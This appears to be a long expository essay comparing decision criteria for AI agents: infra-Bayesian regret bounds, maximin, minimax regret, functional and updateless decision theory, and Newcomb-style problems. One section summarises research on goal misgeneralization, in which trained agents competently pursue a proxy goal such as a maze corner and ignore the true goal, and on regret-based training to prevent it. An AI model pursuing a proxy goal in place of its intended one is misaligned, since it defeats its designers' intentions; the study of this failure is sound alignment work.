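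The thesis proves that regret in a class of problems that includes this one grows roughly as the square root of the number of rounds. Ignoring constants and logarithms, that is a loss of 100 over 10,000 rounds, or 0.01 per round, and 0.001 per round over a million. Appel and Kosoy improved the bound so that it grows in proportion to the number of unknown quantities instead of the square of that number. They also proved a square-root bound for environments in which each round has several steps, where the best earlier bound grew as the two-thirds power of the number of rounds. *Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) studies prediction when a hypothesis may allow several answers. Depending on the hypotheses, the fewest mistakes a learner can guarantee over N predictions is constant, proportional to √N, or proportional to N, up to logarithmic factors.

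None of this ensures that a computer can run the learner in a reasonable time. Kosoy and Pathak give the first fast algorithm, for the case where the arms and the outcomes each form a ball. The learner keeps a guess about which average outcomes each arm allows and plays the arm with the best worst case under that guess. If the outcomes don't fit the guess, the learner widens it. Otherwise, the reward is close to what the learner expected. Checking the guess at fixed intervals gives regret of about T^(2/3). The AI model GPT-6 Astra improved this to √T with a version that stops playing an arm as soon as the evidence against the guess is strong enough.

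Small changes make the problem NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every case quickly. For example, replacing the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the set of all probability distributions over a finite list of results, makes finding the best arm hard even for an agent that knows the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a problem where finding the best arm is easy once the agent knows the hypothesis, but learning the hypothesis is hard.

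### The hot stove

*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* describes the general guarantees proved so far as "pretty weak". They can permit obviously foolish behaviour when things go better than the agent can explain.

In a numerical version of the essay's example, each step brings good or bad news, and bad news adds 3 to the agent's loss. Touching a hot stove adds another 1 and has no effect on the news. One possible policy touches the stove for as long as the news strictly alternates between good and bad, then never touches it again. In this version, the agent's hypotheses limit only the chance of bad news at each step.

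If a hypothesis sets no limits at all, the worst case for a sensible policy is constant bad news, with a loss of 3 per step. Constant bad news is also the worst case for the foolish policy, even though it breaks the pattern and so stops the agent touching the stove. With alternating news, the foolish policy loses only 2.5 per step, 1.5 from the news and 1 from the stove. Under hypotheses that leave the news partly to chance, the pattern soon breaks anyway. The foolish policy therefore has low regret under every hypothesis, but in a world where the news does alternate, the agent burns its hand at every step.

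Adding the hypothesis that every second piece of news is good solves this. A sensible policy then loses at most 1.5 per step and the foolish one can lose 2.5, so the foolish one no longer has low regret.

The extra hypothesis needn't describe the pattern exactly. Suppose the bad news comes on square-free steps, those whose number is not divisible by 4, 9, 16 or any other square above 1. About 61 per cent of steps are square-free. A simple hypothesis says that the news is good on every step divisible by 4 or 9, which leaves at most two thirds of steps for bad news. A sensible policy then loses at most 2 per step, while one that touches the stove throughout the square-free pattern loses about 2.8. Low regret therefore rules out the second policy, although no hypothesis fully describes the pattern. The essay presents this as a real improvement on classical learning theory, where a learner may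 respond in any way to a pattern that none of its hypotheses produce.

It is difficult to find hypotheses that account for enough of the good luck an agent might have. One suggestion is that the average loss from everything unrelated to the stove stays below a certain amount. But if the average covers a fixed number of steps, a long enough run of bad luck refutes the hypothesis, and if it covers the agent's whole life, the agent cannot test the hypothesis in time to use the result. The theorems also mostly exclude traps, which are mistakes that an agent can never undo.

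### Keeping to a plan

Maximin can lead an agent to abandon its own plan when it receives new information. Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball. If it is yellow, the agent gets 10. Otherwise, the agent learns only that the ball isn't yellow and chooses between a bet that pays 10 on red and one that pays 10 on black.

Before the draw, planning to bet on black is better. The agent then wins if the ball is black or yellow. The chance of that is exactly two thirds, so the plan guarantees 6.67. Planning to bet on red guarantees only 3.33, because there may be no yellow balls.

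After learning that the ball isn't yellow, the agent might update every distribution in its credal set by Bayes' rule. The chance of black could now be zero, but the chance of red is at least one third. The bet on red guarantees 3.33 and the bet on black guarantees nothing, so the agent switches to red.

The agent can avoid this by choosing a whole policy in advance and following it. The infra-Bayesian update rule has the same effect, because it records what the agent would have earned in the cases the observation ruled out. With k black balls, the bet on black is worth 10k/90, and the recorded value of the yellow balls is 10(60 − k)/90. These add to 6.67 for every k, so the agent still bets on black. Kosoy acknowledged to Filan that Gilboa and Schmeidler had already considered an equivalent rule, though in a different mathematical form.

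### Dealing with predictors

In Newcomb-like problems, Omega simulates the agent, so it cannot fit inside the agent's hypotheses. A theory for worlds too large to model should therefore help with these problems. Gelb gives an example with two independent yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to have either answer. Omega asks one of them, and the agent may bet on the answer, winning $1.10 if it is right and losing $1 if it is wrong. Bob, a Bayesian, always thinks that one answer is at least 50 per cent likely, so he expects to gain at least five cents and bets. Omega foresees his answers and asks a question he will get wrong, unless he would get both right. Bob therefore loses three times in four, and loses 47.5 cents on average.

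An infra-Bayesian agent's credal set can include every way Omega might choose the question. Whatever answers the agent plans to give, at least one of those ways makes it lose on average, so it declines to bet. Bob could also protect himself by tossing a coin that Omega cannot predict, which would make him right half the time whichever question Omega asked.

Kosoy explained to Filan how the theory handles Newcomb's problem. Under the agent's hypothesis, Omega can make any prediction, but a false one leads to infinite utility, so the worst case is always a correct prediction. Taking one box then guarantees $1,000,000 and taking both guarantees $1,000, so the agent takes one. An accurate predictor never makes a false prediction, so the agent never sees evidence against this strange hypothesis. A later version uses an empty credal set to represent a false prediction as impossible, and needs no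 infinite utility.

The same method works for counterfactual mugging, in which Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $1,000,000, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that decides only after seeing heads keeps its money, while one that chooses its policy in advance plans to pay, because that policy is worth $499,950 on average.

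The method fails when both boxes are transparent and Omega fills the second only if it predicts that the agent would take that box alone on seeing it full. Even if the agent plans to do that, Omega could predict otherwise and leave the box empty. The agent would then never see a full box, so nothing would expose the false prediction. The plan therefore guarantees no more than $1,000, which the agent can also get by planning to take both boxes. In general, the theory has trouble when the outcome depends on what the agent would do in a situation that has no chance of arising. Such a problem can still be fair, since any two agents with the same policy get the same payoff.

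A little noise fixes this. If there is a small chance that the second box is full whatever Omega predicts, a false prediction might be discovered, so it is no longer the worst case. The agent can get the same effect by occasionally acting at random. Kosoy called this solution "a little hacky".

### A first implementation

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built the first small infra-Bayesian learning agent, described in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds $1 and the opaque box holds $10 or nothing. The agent chose optimally, taking only the opaque box when the predictor's accuracy was above 55 per cent and both boxes when it was below. It knew the payoffs and the accuracy in advance, so this tested its ability to evaluate whole policies more than its caution.

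Another experiment tested the caution. One of two arms pays 1 with probability 0.7, and the other pays 1 with probability 0.3. In a risky world, the better-paying arm also has a small chance of losing 1,000. The Bayesian agents assign a probability to the world being risky, but the infra-Bayesian agent does not. Regret here is relative to the best possible policy, not the best guarantee.

| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
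|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent's caution helps a great deal when the Bayesian agent has a badly wrong prior, and makes no difference when the Bayesian agent correctly expects danger. In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent avoids the rare catastrophes, but its median regret is about a hundred times the Bayesian agent's because it keeps choosing the arm with the lower reward.

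## The view that worst-case regret should be smallest

Maximin ranks procedures only by their worst payoff, so it ignores the reward that the infra-Bayesian agent gave up in mostly safe worlds. A designer who wants to count such missed opportunities can use minimax regret, which ranks procedures by their largest shortfall from the best available result. In the table of four procedures, C ranks first by this measure.

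### When nothing the agent does will help

In his 1951 review, Savage objected that Wald's rule was too pessimistic. According to Giocoli, one of his reasons was that an agent following the rule may act as if it knew nothing, however much evidence it collects. Savage illustrates this in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972) with a ladder that may be defective. Throwing it away and buying another loses 1. Using it gains 1 if it is sound and loses 10 if it is defective. The last row of the table adds a free test that is right nine times in ten.

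| Procedure | Payoff if defective | Payoff if sound | Regret if defective | Regret if sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the ladder away | −1 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| Use it | −10 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| Do what the test suggests | −1.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.2 |

An agent using maximin throws the ladder away whatever the test shows, because doing so guarantees −1. Following the test guarantees only −1.9, because the test sometimes passes a defective ladder. Even a perfect test would only raise that guarantee to −1. By the regret standard, following the test is the best of the three options because its largest regret, 0.9, is the smallest.

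If the ladder is defective, the owner can do no better than −1. Maximin goes wrong here because it secures that −1 however much this lowers the payoff in the other case. Regret subtracts the part of the loss that no choice could have avoided.

The same thing happens when the columns are whole problems. Suppose the table of four procedures gains a third problem that pays 0 whatever the agent does. No procedure can now guarantee more than 0, so maximin now ranks B and D equally, although B dominates D. The new problem only adds a column of zeros to the regret table, so C still has the smallest worst-case regret.

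Savage has another example in which a player must guess whether the odd one out of three coins is a penny or a dime. A wrong guess costs 8, and looking at one coin first costs 1. The player also pays a tax of 10 if the odd coin is a penny and receives a bonus of 20 if it is a dime, whatever the guess, so neither affects regret. Under the regret standard, the player looks at a coin chosen at random and guesses that the odd coin is the other kind, as most people would. That guess is wrong a third of the time, so the expected regret is 1 + 8/3, or about 3.67, compared with 4 for guessing at random without looking. A maximin player never looks and always guesses "penny", because only that guarantees losing no more than the tax.

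The two standards agree when the best attainable payoff is the same in every column. Wald considered such problems typical, which is partly why Savage at first thought the regret version was Wald's. According to Savage, Wald said in conversation that it was Savage's invention and expressed tentative sympathy for it.

Evil problems still matter when procedures are judged by regret, because some simple rule does well on each of them. Suppose the problem class contains an evil problem for every procedure being compared, each paying $2,000 for differing from that procedure and $1,000 for matching it. Every procedure then has a regret of $1,000 on its own evil problem. Under this standard, a procedure with a larger regret on another problem ranks lower, but all procedures whose largest regret is $1,000 tie.

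Minimising the largest regret can also lead an agent to refuse useful information. Suppose there are three states and two acts. The first act has regrets of 0, 4 and 0, and the second has regrets of 4, 0 and 1. Choosing between them with a fair coin gives a largest regret of 2, and no rule does better without evidence that separates the first two states. A test that detects only the third state would let the agent avoid the second act there, but any fee would raise the largest regret above 2, so the agent never pays for the test. Giovanni Parmigiani made an argument of this kind in 1992, suggesting that minimax regret has the same flaw as the rule Savage criticised. Sadler (2015) discusses the argument and finds it less damaging to minimax regret than Parmigiani suggested.

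### A small largest regret

Minimax regret still doesn't take into account how likely each state is. In the 1950s, Savage imagined an even-money bet that internal combustion engines in American cars would be obsolete by 1970. Taking the bet has a regret of one stake if the engines survive, and refusing it has a regret of one stake if they don't. Under minimax regret, the best choice is therefore to toss a coin to decide whether to bet, although almost anyone at the time would have refused.

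Savage concluded that nobody could defend the minimax-regret rule for every case, but he thought it persuasive when the largest regret is small. If a friend recommends another act on a broker's tip, one can answer that the friend's act might lose a great deal, while the minimax-regret act can lose only a little compared with the best choice. This answer is somewhat persuasive even to people who have their own probabilities but do not trust them much.

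Evidence often makes the largest regret small. If the ladder test is right 99 times in 100, the largest regret from following it is only 0.09. Savage thought any good case for the rule depended on easily obtained evidence like this being common.

Savage later gave up on the rule. Giocoli quotes him as calling the minimax theory of statistics "an acknowledged failure" in 1961, and in a preface written in 1971 Savage listed minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of statistics. By then he thought statisticians should use personal probabilities instead.

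### Manski and the choice of states

The economist Charles Manski has argued since 2004 that maximum regret is an attractive measure because it is the furthest a choice can fall short of the best one, whatever the truth is. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, first written in 2025, he and Jeff Dominitz ask what decision theory implies for attempts to build machines more intelligent than people.

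They do not tell AI designers to use minimax regret. In their view, decision theory gives no reason to call Bayes, maximin or minimax regret the most intelligent, and each is at most a reasonable way to choose among undominated acts. They think intelligence depends on which states a decision maker treats as possible. It should exclude the states that existing knowledge rules out, and no others.

One example is an American election poll from May 2024, in which 54.4 per cent of respondents supported Donald Trump but the response rate was below 1.4 per cent. If the people who did not respond could have any preferences at all, his support in the whole population could be anywhere from 0.7 to 99.4 per cent.

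Suppose a pollster must state one figure, the loss is the squared error, and sampling error is small enough to ignore. Under minimax regret, the pollster should state the middle of the range of possible support, about 50 per cent, which could be wrong by as much as 49 points. If the pollster assumes that support among non-respondents is within five points of support among respondents, the range shrinks to roughly 49.5 to 59.3 per cent, and the middle, 54.4, can be wrong by at most five points. The criterion is the same in both cases, so the improvement comes entirely from the assumption, which needs evidence. Dominitz and Manski suggest combining follow-up studies of non-respondents with election results to get it.

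They doubt that machine learning, on its current path, will produce better assumptions than people do, because its published methods usually assume that missing data resemble the data at hand. They base this on the research literature and do not test an AI system. They also allow that people may be missing a clear reason to prefer one criterion, and that a different kind of AI could one day find it.

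Their advice about states matters a great deal to a designer who uses minimax regret, because a single column can determine which procedure the designer chooses. If a problem is added to the table on which B gets 20 and the other procedures get nothing, the designer will choose B, however unlikely that problem is.

### Adding a procedure that nobody chooses

The rows matter too, which is the basis of the standard objection to minimax regret. Suppose somebody proposes a fifth procedure, E, which gets 0 on the first problem and 10 on the second. The best available payoff on the second problem rises from 3 to 10, and the regrets change:

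| Procedure | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Regret on 1 | Regret on 2 | Largest regret | Largest regret before E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| C | 8 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| E | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | – |

The choice moves from C to B, although the payoffs of B and C have not changed and the designer does not choose E. This is like a diner switching from fish to chicken on hearing that the kitchen also has steak. Maximin and averaging under a fixed prior never do this, because they score each procedure from its own row alone. Under minimax regret, a developer who prefers B to C could manipulate the result by adding E to the comparison.

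The objection still holds if the agent can randomise between procedures, but it needs a different example. In the original example, the agent does best with a mixture that includes E, such as half A and half E, which has a regret of 5 on both problems. E is therefore no longer an unused option. But if the new procedure gets 0 and 4 instead of 0 and 10, adding it changes the best choice from a mixture of one quarter A and three quarters C to C alone, which has a regret of 2 on each problem. The agent's choice changes even though it doesn't use the new procedure.

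A defender of regret can reply that E is relevant even if nobody chooses it, because its availability changes what the agent could have achieved. On the second problem, an agent that follows C gives up 1 without E and 8 with E available, which matters to anyone who cares about missed opportunities. This reply explains why the ranking changes, but it will not persuade someone who thinks only the payoffs an agent actually gets should count.

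Savage's reply treats each column as the belief of a different person. In the 1951 review, he presented minimax regret as a compromise for a group whose members share the same aims but disagree about the facts. Suppose one member is sure that the agent will face the first problem and another is sure that it will face the second. Before E is available, choosing C means that they give up 2 and 1 respectively, each judged by that member's own belief. Once E is available, choosing C means that the second member gives up 8. Giocoli reports that Savage saw no paradox in a group reaching a different compromise when some of its members prefer the new option.

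Savage gives an example in which such a compromise works well. Peter is certain that 55 per cent of a large electorate voted for a proposal, and Paul is certain that 55 per cent voted against it. They must place one joint bet on which side won the majority. Without evidence they could only toss a coin, but they first see a random sample of 1,001 ballots. Under minimax regret, they then bet on whichever side wins the sample. Each thinks there is only about a 0.0008 chance that the sample will mislead them, so each can accept the plan while remaining sure that the other is wrong.

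Savage acknowledged problems with the group version. An opinion counts the same whether one member holds it or a hundred do, and members may lie about their opinions to shift the compromise. A single designer with no group to satisfy needs a different reply to the objection.

The designer could fix the benchmark in advance by measuring regret against every procedure that anyone could write, not just those on a shortlist. E then counts from the start, so adding it to the shortlist doesn't change any procedure's regret. This benchmark is demanding because, on each problem, it is the score of whatever rule suits that problem best, such as "always guess 5" when the rod is 5 units long.

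### An agent that learns the wrong goal

Minimax regret is also used to train AI agents. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards, and training usually aims for the highest average reward over a fixed mix of situations. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies a failure that can occur with this aim.

Suppose a simulated mouse learns to find cheese in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the top left corner. It may learn to go to the corner instead of to the cheese. If the cheese is later somewhere else, the mouse still navigates skilfully to the corner. This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its abilities in new situations but uses them to pursue a proxy goal that required much the same behaviour as the true goal during training.

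Abdel Sadek and colleagues call each maze a level and sort levels by whether they can distinguish the proxy goal from the true goal. On a non-distinguishing level, every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal. On a distinguishing level, some policy that is best for the proxy goal scores more than a fixed amount C below the best possible result on the true goal. Distinguishing levels make up a share α of the training mix and a larger share β of the levels the agent meets after training. The dangerous case is when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1.

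Their first theorem is about average reward. Suppose the total reward on each level is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and training finds some policy whose average reward is within ε of the best possible. If α is no larger than ε, then at least one such policy pursues the proxy goal perfectly after training and falls more than βC short of the best possible average on the true goal.

The proof uses a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere. It loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on distinguishing ones, so its average loss in training is at most α. If 1 per cent of training levels are distinguishing, a policy that ignores the cheese loses at most 0.01 on average. If all later levels are distinguishing and C is 0.5, the same policy loses more than 0.5. The theorem shows that such a policy can pass training, but not how often training will produce one.

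In the second theorem, an adversary replaces the fixed mix of levels with the one on which the policy has the highest expected regret. If a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the smallest possible, its reward on the true goal is within ε of the best possible under every mix of levels in the class.

The policy can see which level it is on, so a single policy can do the best thing on every level, and the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε on each level, and so at most ε on average, whatever the mix. Conversely, a policy that is within ε of the best under every mix has a worst-case regret of at most ε.

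Unlike this policy, none of the four procedures in the table is best in every column. If training were perfect, maximising the average would also find this policy, as long as every level had some weight. Regret helps because training is imperfect, and a large failure on a rare level barely lowers the average. The theorem is therefore a good argument for minimax regret as a training target, but it helps little in choosing between A, B and C.

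Maximin fails in the mazes for the reason Savage gave. Walls sometimes cut the mouse off from the cheese, and every policy then gets 0. All policies therefore have the same worst case, so maximin cannot rank them. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents against an adversary that looked for mazes with low rewards, usually about 80 per cent of the mazes it kept were unsolvable, compared with about 18 per cent of the ordinary training mazes. The agents did badly even on mazes with the cheese in the corner.

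### Three grid worlds

They tested the theorems in three simulated worlds, each a maze on a 13-by-13 grid:

| World | Reward | Usual training level | Distinguishing level | Proxy goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | 1 for reaching the cheese | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese anywhere | Reach the corner |
| Cheese on a Dish | 1 for reaching the cheese | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish usually apart | Reach the dish |
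| Keys and Chests | 1 for each chest opened, using up a key | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | Collect keys as well as chests |

The share of distinguishing levels in training ranged from one in 100,000 to one in ten, with extra runs at zero and 100 per cent. After training, every agent faced new levels from the distinguishing generator.

Ordinary training used domain randomization, which continually draws new levels from the fixed mix. The two rival methods come from unsupervised environment design, in which a program acts as the adversary and changes the mix as the agent learns. Prioritized level replay (PLR) draws new levels from the original mix, estimates the agent's regret on them, and keeps those with the highest estimates in a stock of 4,096 levels. It trains the agent only on levels from the stock. ACCEL does this too, and also makes altered copies of levels in the stock,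 for instance by adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point. In the main experiments, the changes could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one, so ACCEL could make more of these rare levels only after drawing one from the original mix.

Both methods need a value for the best possible reward on a level to estimate regret. One estimator uses the highest reward the agent has earned there, which underestimates regret on levels where the agent has never done well. If the mouse has never reached the cheese in some maze, its estimated regret there is zero. The other calculates the best possible reward exactly from the maze's layout, which is possible in these small worlds but seldom in realistic tasks.

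Agents trained with domain randomization misgeneralized in Cheese in the Corner and in Keys and Chests until about 10 per cent of training levels were distinguishing. In Cheese on a Dish, about 1 per cent was enough to prevent this. The agents that misgeneralized still did well on ordinary levels, but on distinguishing levels they competently pursued the wrong goal, reaching the corner, reaching the dish or hoarding keys, depending on the environment.

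The regret-based methods mostly succeeded with smaller shares of distinguishing levels. In Cheese in the Corner, both methods worked with either estimator when 1 per cent of training levels were distinguishing. ACCEL with exact regret was the most reliable combination, and worked in all three worlds even when only one training level in 100,000 was distinguishing. The other combinations failed once distinguishing levels became rare enough.

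In Cheese on a Dish, Abdel Sadek and colleagues ran domain randomization for 1.5 billion steps, and at the lowest shares it still did worse than most regret-based methods did after 200 million. The regret-based runs took about twice as long per training step, though, because the adversary also evaluates levels that it does not use for training.

The worst result for regret came in Keys and Chests, where ACCEL with the sampled estimator did worse than domain randomization. Distinguishing levels have few chests, so the agent seldom earns a high reward by luck, and the estimator underestimates how much better the agent could do. ACCEL probably made this worse by copying the wrong levels. With exact regret, ACCEL succeeded in the same world, which suggests that the estimates caused the failure.

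The size of the effect also depends on how noticeable the proxy is. In Cheese on a Dish, the agent's input showed the dish's position six times and the cheese's only once. When the input showed each position once, all the methods, including domain randomization, were fairly robust even at small shares.

### What the guarantee needs

The second theorem covers only levels that the adversary can reach. When no training levels were distinguishing, PLR and the main version of ACCEL had none to amplify, and their agents misgeneralized. Another version of ACCEL, which could move the cheese anywhere, succeeded even then. So the designer doesn't have to know what the proxy goal is, but does need a way to generate levels where pursuing it leads to different behavior than pursuing the true goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect this to become easier as AI improves, because more capable systems should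 be better at finding or building rare levels with high regret.

The agent must also be able to tell which level it is on. Suppose two levels look identical, but going left gives a reward of 1 on one and going right gives a reward of 1 on the other. Choosing by coin toss has an expected regret of one half on each level, and no policy has a smaller worst-case regret. If there is also an easy level that the agent can recognise, a policy that tosses a coin on the first two levels and gets 0.4 less than the best possible reward on the easy one still has a maximum regret of one half, so it still satisfies minimax regret. In such cases the theorem's guarantee weakens by the difference between the regret that is unavoidable in the worst case and the regret that is unavoidable after training, which can be as much as one half here.

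A stricter rule would go on to reduce regret on the remaining levels once regret on the worst ones can fall no further. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest such a refinement, following work by Michael Beukman and others in 2024. They also cite Alexander Rutherford and colleagues (2024) on better estimates of regret, and Nathan Monette and colleagues (2025) on training methods that converge more reliably.

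Finally, the reward must be correct on the rare levels. This is easy in the mazes, where the program gives a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese wherever it is. Designers of real tasks usually check their rewards against common situations, and mistakes are most likely in unusual ones. An adversary that searches for high regret will also find levels where a faulty reward penalises good behaviour, and a more capable adversary would find more of them. The agent then trains on these levels repeatedly.

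## The view that the standard should be narrowed to fair problems or to what can be computed

Minimax regret counts every missed reward against an agent, including rewards that only a differently built agent could have collected. Some theorists think this standard is too strict. They would call an agent optimal if it does best on every fair problem, or if it does as well as its knowledge and computer allow.

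### Fair problems only

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no decision theory beats all others in every setting, and write that "dominance of that form is impossible". They make the narrower claim that functional decision theory does better than causal and evidential decision theory on fair problems where the agent's beliefs are accurate. They could not construct an intuitively fair problem on which it loses to a rival.

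In one of their examples, a blackmailer can start a program that will publish a secret, costing her and the agent $1,000,000 each, unless the agent sends her $1,000 within a day. She predicts the agent perfectly and starts the program only if she expects payment. Once it is running, causal and evidential agents pay because they would rather lose $1,000 than $1,000,000, so she blackmails them. A functional agent reasons that if its decision function returned "refuse", she would never have started the program, so it refuses and she does not blackmail it. Even if she wrongly expected payment 0.09 per cent of the time, refusing would cost $900 on average, which is less than the $1,000 she demands.

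*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) made the case to philosophers. In its title story, an agent in Damascus learns that Death will come for it tomorrow in whichever city Death has predicted it will be. Fleeing to Aleppo costs $1,000, and survival is worth $1,000,000. A functional agent expects Death to find it in either city, so it stays and saves the $1,000. A causal agent treats Death's location as fixed, so whichever city it expects to choose, the other looks safer. Yudkowsky and Soares add that a causal agent would refuse to pay $1 for a coin that Death cannot predict, although tossing it would give the agent an even chance of survival. *New paper* (2017), an announcement by MIRI, the research institute that Soares then directed, reports that functional decision theory earned more than all earlier theories in every case the announced paper considered.

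A general argument also supports theories of this kind. Soares and Fallenstein (2015) point out in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that an agent choosing among whole policies can always pick the one that an agent reacting to each observation would have followed, while the reverse is not true. On a fair problem, a policy has the same payoff whoever follows it, so an agent that chooses among whole policies and knows every policy's payoff can never do worse than a rival.

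However, an agent may have no way to find out how well each policy would do. Someone can build an evil problem for a functional agent by keeping a copy of that agent and penalising any agent that acts as the copy does. This problem is fair and the functional agent always loses, so the simple form of the claim is false.

Yudkowsky and Soares consider this case intuitively unfair to the functional agent. They would compare its result with a causal agent's result when the copy is also causal. Both agents then lose, so the problem no longer distinguishes between the theories. But they do not know how to translate problems this way in general. For instance, if a causal trader enters a market where most traders use functional decision theory, replacing everyone's software with causal decision theory would create a different market. They conclude that they do not yet know whether functional decision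 theory is optimal, or what optimality formally means.

### Giving the agent the missing facts

If an agent fails on a fair problem only because it cannot work out the payoffs, we can ask what it would need to know. For example, in the post *a counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals*, an agent chooses between action 1, which pays 10 if arithmetic is consistent and 0 otherwise, and action 2, which pays 5. The agent takes action 1 only if it can prove in Peano Arithmetic that doing so pays 10.

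Arithmetic is consistent, so action 1 does yield 10, but the agent cannot prove this. If it found a proof, it would take action 1, and arithmetic could prove that it had done so. Arithmetic could then prove that the payoff was 10, and hence that arithmetic is consistent, which Gödel showed it cannot do. The agent therefore takes action 2 and gets 5. With the consistency of arithmetic as an extra axiom, it can find the proof and get 10.

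Benja Fallenstein proved that for every provably fair problem, there is a true statement φ that, when added as an axiom, lets the modal updateless decision theory agent get the best outcome any agent can get on that problem. This is the proof-searching agent from the earlier discussion of evil problems, which looks for proofs about the best outcomes first. Vladimir Slepnev wrote this version of updateless decision theory in provability logic.

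To prove this, let φ list the outcome of each action. Fairness guarantees that such a list exists. Let j be the best outcome on it and i an action that leads to j. With φ, the agent can prove that taking i leads to j, because fairness means it would get whatever any other agent gets for taking i. The agent finds this proof unless it first finds a proof that some action leads to an outcome at least as good as j. In that case, it takes that action and, since its axioms are true, gets that outcome.

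An axiom that lists the payoffs supplies the answer directly. Fallenstein and Marcello Herreshoff found that a less tailored kind of axiom also works, according to a comment on *Improving the modal UDT optimality result*. The first axiom states that arithmetic is consistent, the second that arithmetic together with the first axiom is consistent, and so on. For each fair problem in the framework, the axioms are strong enough from some point in the series onward.

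The first axiom is enough for the original agent's evil problem, where it allows a proof that action 2 pays $2,000. The theorem is compatible with the impossibility result because one chooses the axiom after seeing the problem, and no single axiom works for every problem.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano suggested a stronger version, which Fallenstein proved in the same post. On any provably fair problem, the updateless agent does at least as well as any rival theory in the framework, provided the agent's axioms are true and prove both what the rival does and what the rival gets. Because the problem is provably fair, the agent can prove that copying the rival would bring the same outcome. Its search reaches that proof unless it has already found one for an outcome at least as good.

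An agent of this kind that does best on even the simplest problems must also take any action that it proves it will not take, which researchers call playing chicken. Suppose instead that it would never take action 1 after finding a proof that it won't. Arithmetic can then prove that if "the agent does not take action 1" is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic therefore proves the statement itself, so the agent doesn't take action 1, however good the outcome would be. The best-first search already plays chicken. Anything follows from a false premise, so a proof that the agent won't take an action also yields a proof that taking it leads to the best outcome, and the agent takes it. Since arithmetic proves no falsehoods, the agent never actually finds such a proof.

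### When the environment looks for proofs

The theorems cover environments that run the agent and respond to its action. A predictor may instead reason about what the agent will do, and no theory in the framework does best with every predictor.

Suppose one room has a prize for the agent if arithmetic proves that it will go left there, and a second room has one if arithmetic proves that it will go right there. A rule that always goes left wins in the first room and one that always goes right wins in the second, but no theory written in provability logic wins in both. Such a theory responds to its surroundings only through facts about what is provable. If arithmetic were inconsistent, it would prove everything, so those facts would be the same in both rooms, and so would the theory's action. Arithmetic can prove this conditional. If it could also prove that the theory goes left in one room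 and right in the other, it would prove its own consistency, which is impossible.

Neither room seems hostile. Like Newcomb's problem, each rewards an agent for being predictable in a certain way. Whether Newcomb's problem is covered depends on whether the predictor runs the agent's program or looks for a proof about it, and the usual description of the problem omits this detail.

Fallenstein also found a problem on which the updateless agent makes a poor choice for what looks like a good reason. Action 2 pays $5. Action 1 pays $10 unless arithmetic proves that the agent will not take it, in which case it pays nothing. A rule that always takes action 1 gets $10, because arithmetic cannot prove that the rule does something else. The updateless agent takes action 2 and gets $5.

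It does so because it can prove that action 1 would pay nothing. The agent can easily prove that action 2 pays $5, so it would take action 1 only after finding a proof that action 1 pays $10 or $5. Suppose arithmetic also proved that action 1 pays nothing. If the agent took action 1, there would be proofs of two incompatible payoffs, and hence a proof that the agent does not take action 1, so the payoff would be nothing. Therefore, if arithmetic proves that action 1 pays nothing, then action 1 does pay nothing. By Löb's theorem, it follows that arithmetic proves that action 1 pays nothing. The statement "if the agent takes action 1, it gets nothing" is true, but only because the agent never takes action 1. Stronger axioms can solve this problem, but one can build a similar problem for an agent that has them.

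Games with other players raise a further difficulty. Soares and Fallenstein describe a game, due to Slepnev, in which a person and an updateless agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise both get nothing. The person remembers that the agent is an excellent predictor and writes 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1, the best reply to 9. It therefore gets $1 while the person gets $9, even though the agent is the better predictor.

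### Thinking for longer than the victim

The updateless agent in these theorems can tell whether a proof exists, however long the proof is, which no computer can do in general. Christiano used the limits of real computers to answer the impossibility result. In drnickbone's simulation problem, the winning agent works out what the simulated victim does and then acts on the answer, so it has to think for longer than the victim. An agent with eleven years to think may well beat one with ten, whatever decision theories they follow.

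Christiano therefore proposed telling an agent what its rival chooses before comparing the two. In the problem with ten boxes, the timeless agent picks at random and wins a tenth of the time. If it learns that its rival will take box 1, it can do the same and win $1,000,000, as long as Omega placed the money by simulating the agent without this information.

Choosing a rule like "always take box 1" for a good reason requires working out where Omega puts the money. Without that work, the rule wins by luck. This answers a possible objection that such a rule wins without any thinking. The theorem by Ebtekar and colleagues treats prediction in much the same way, because a rival's advantage depends on the information its code contains about the data.

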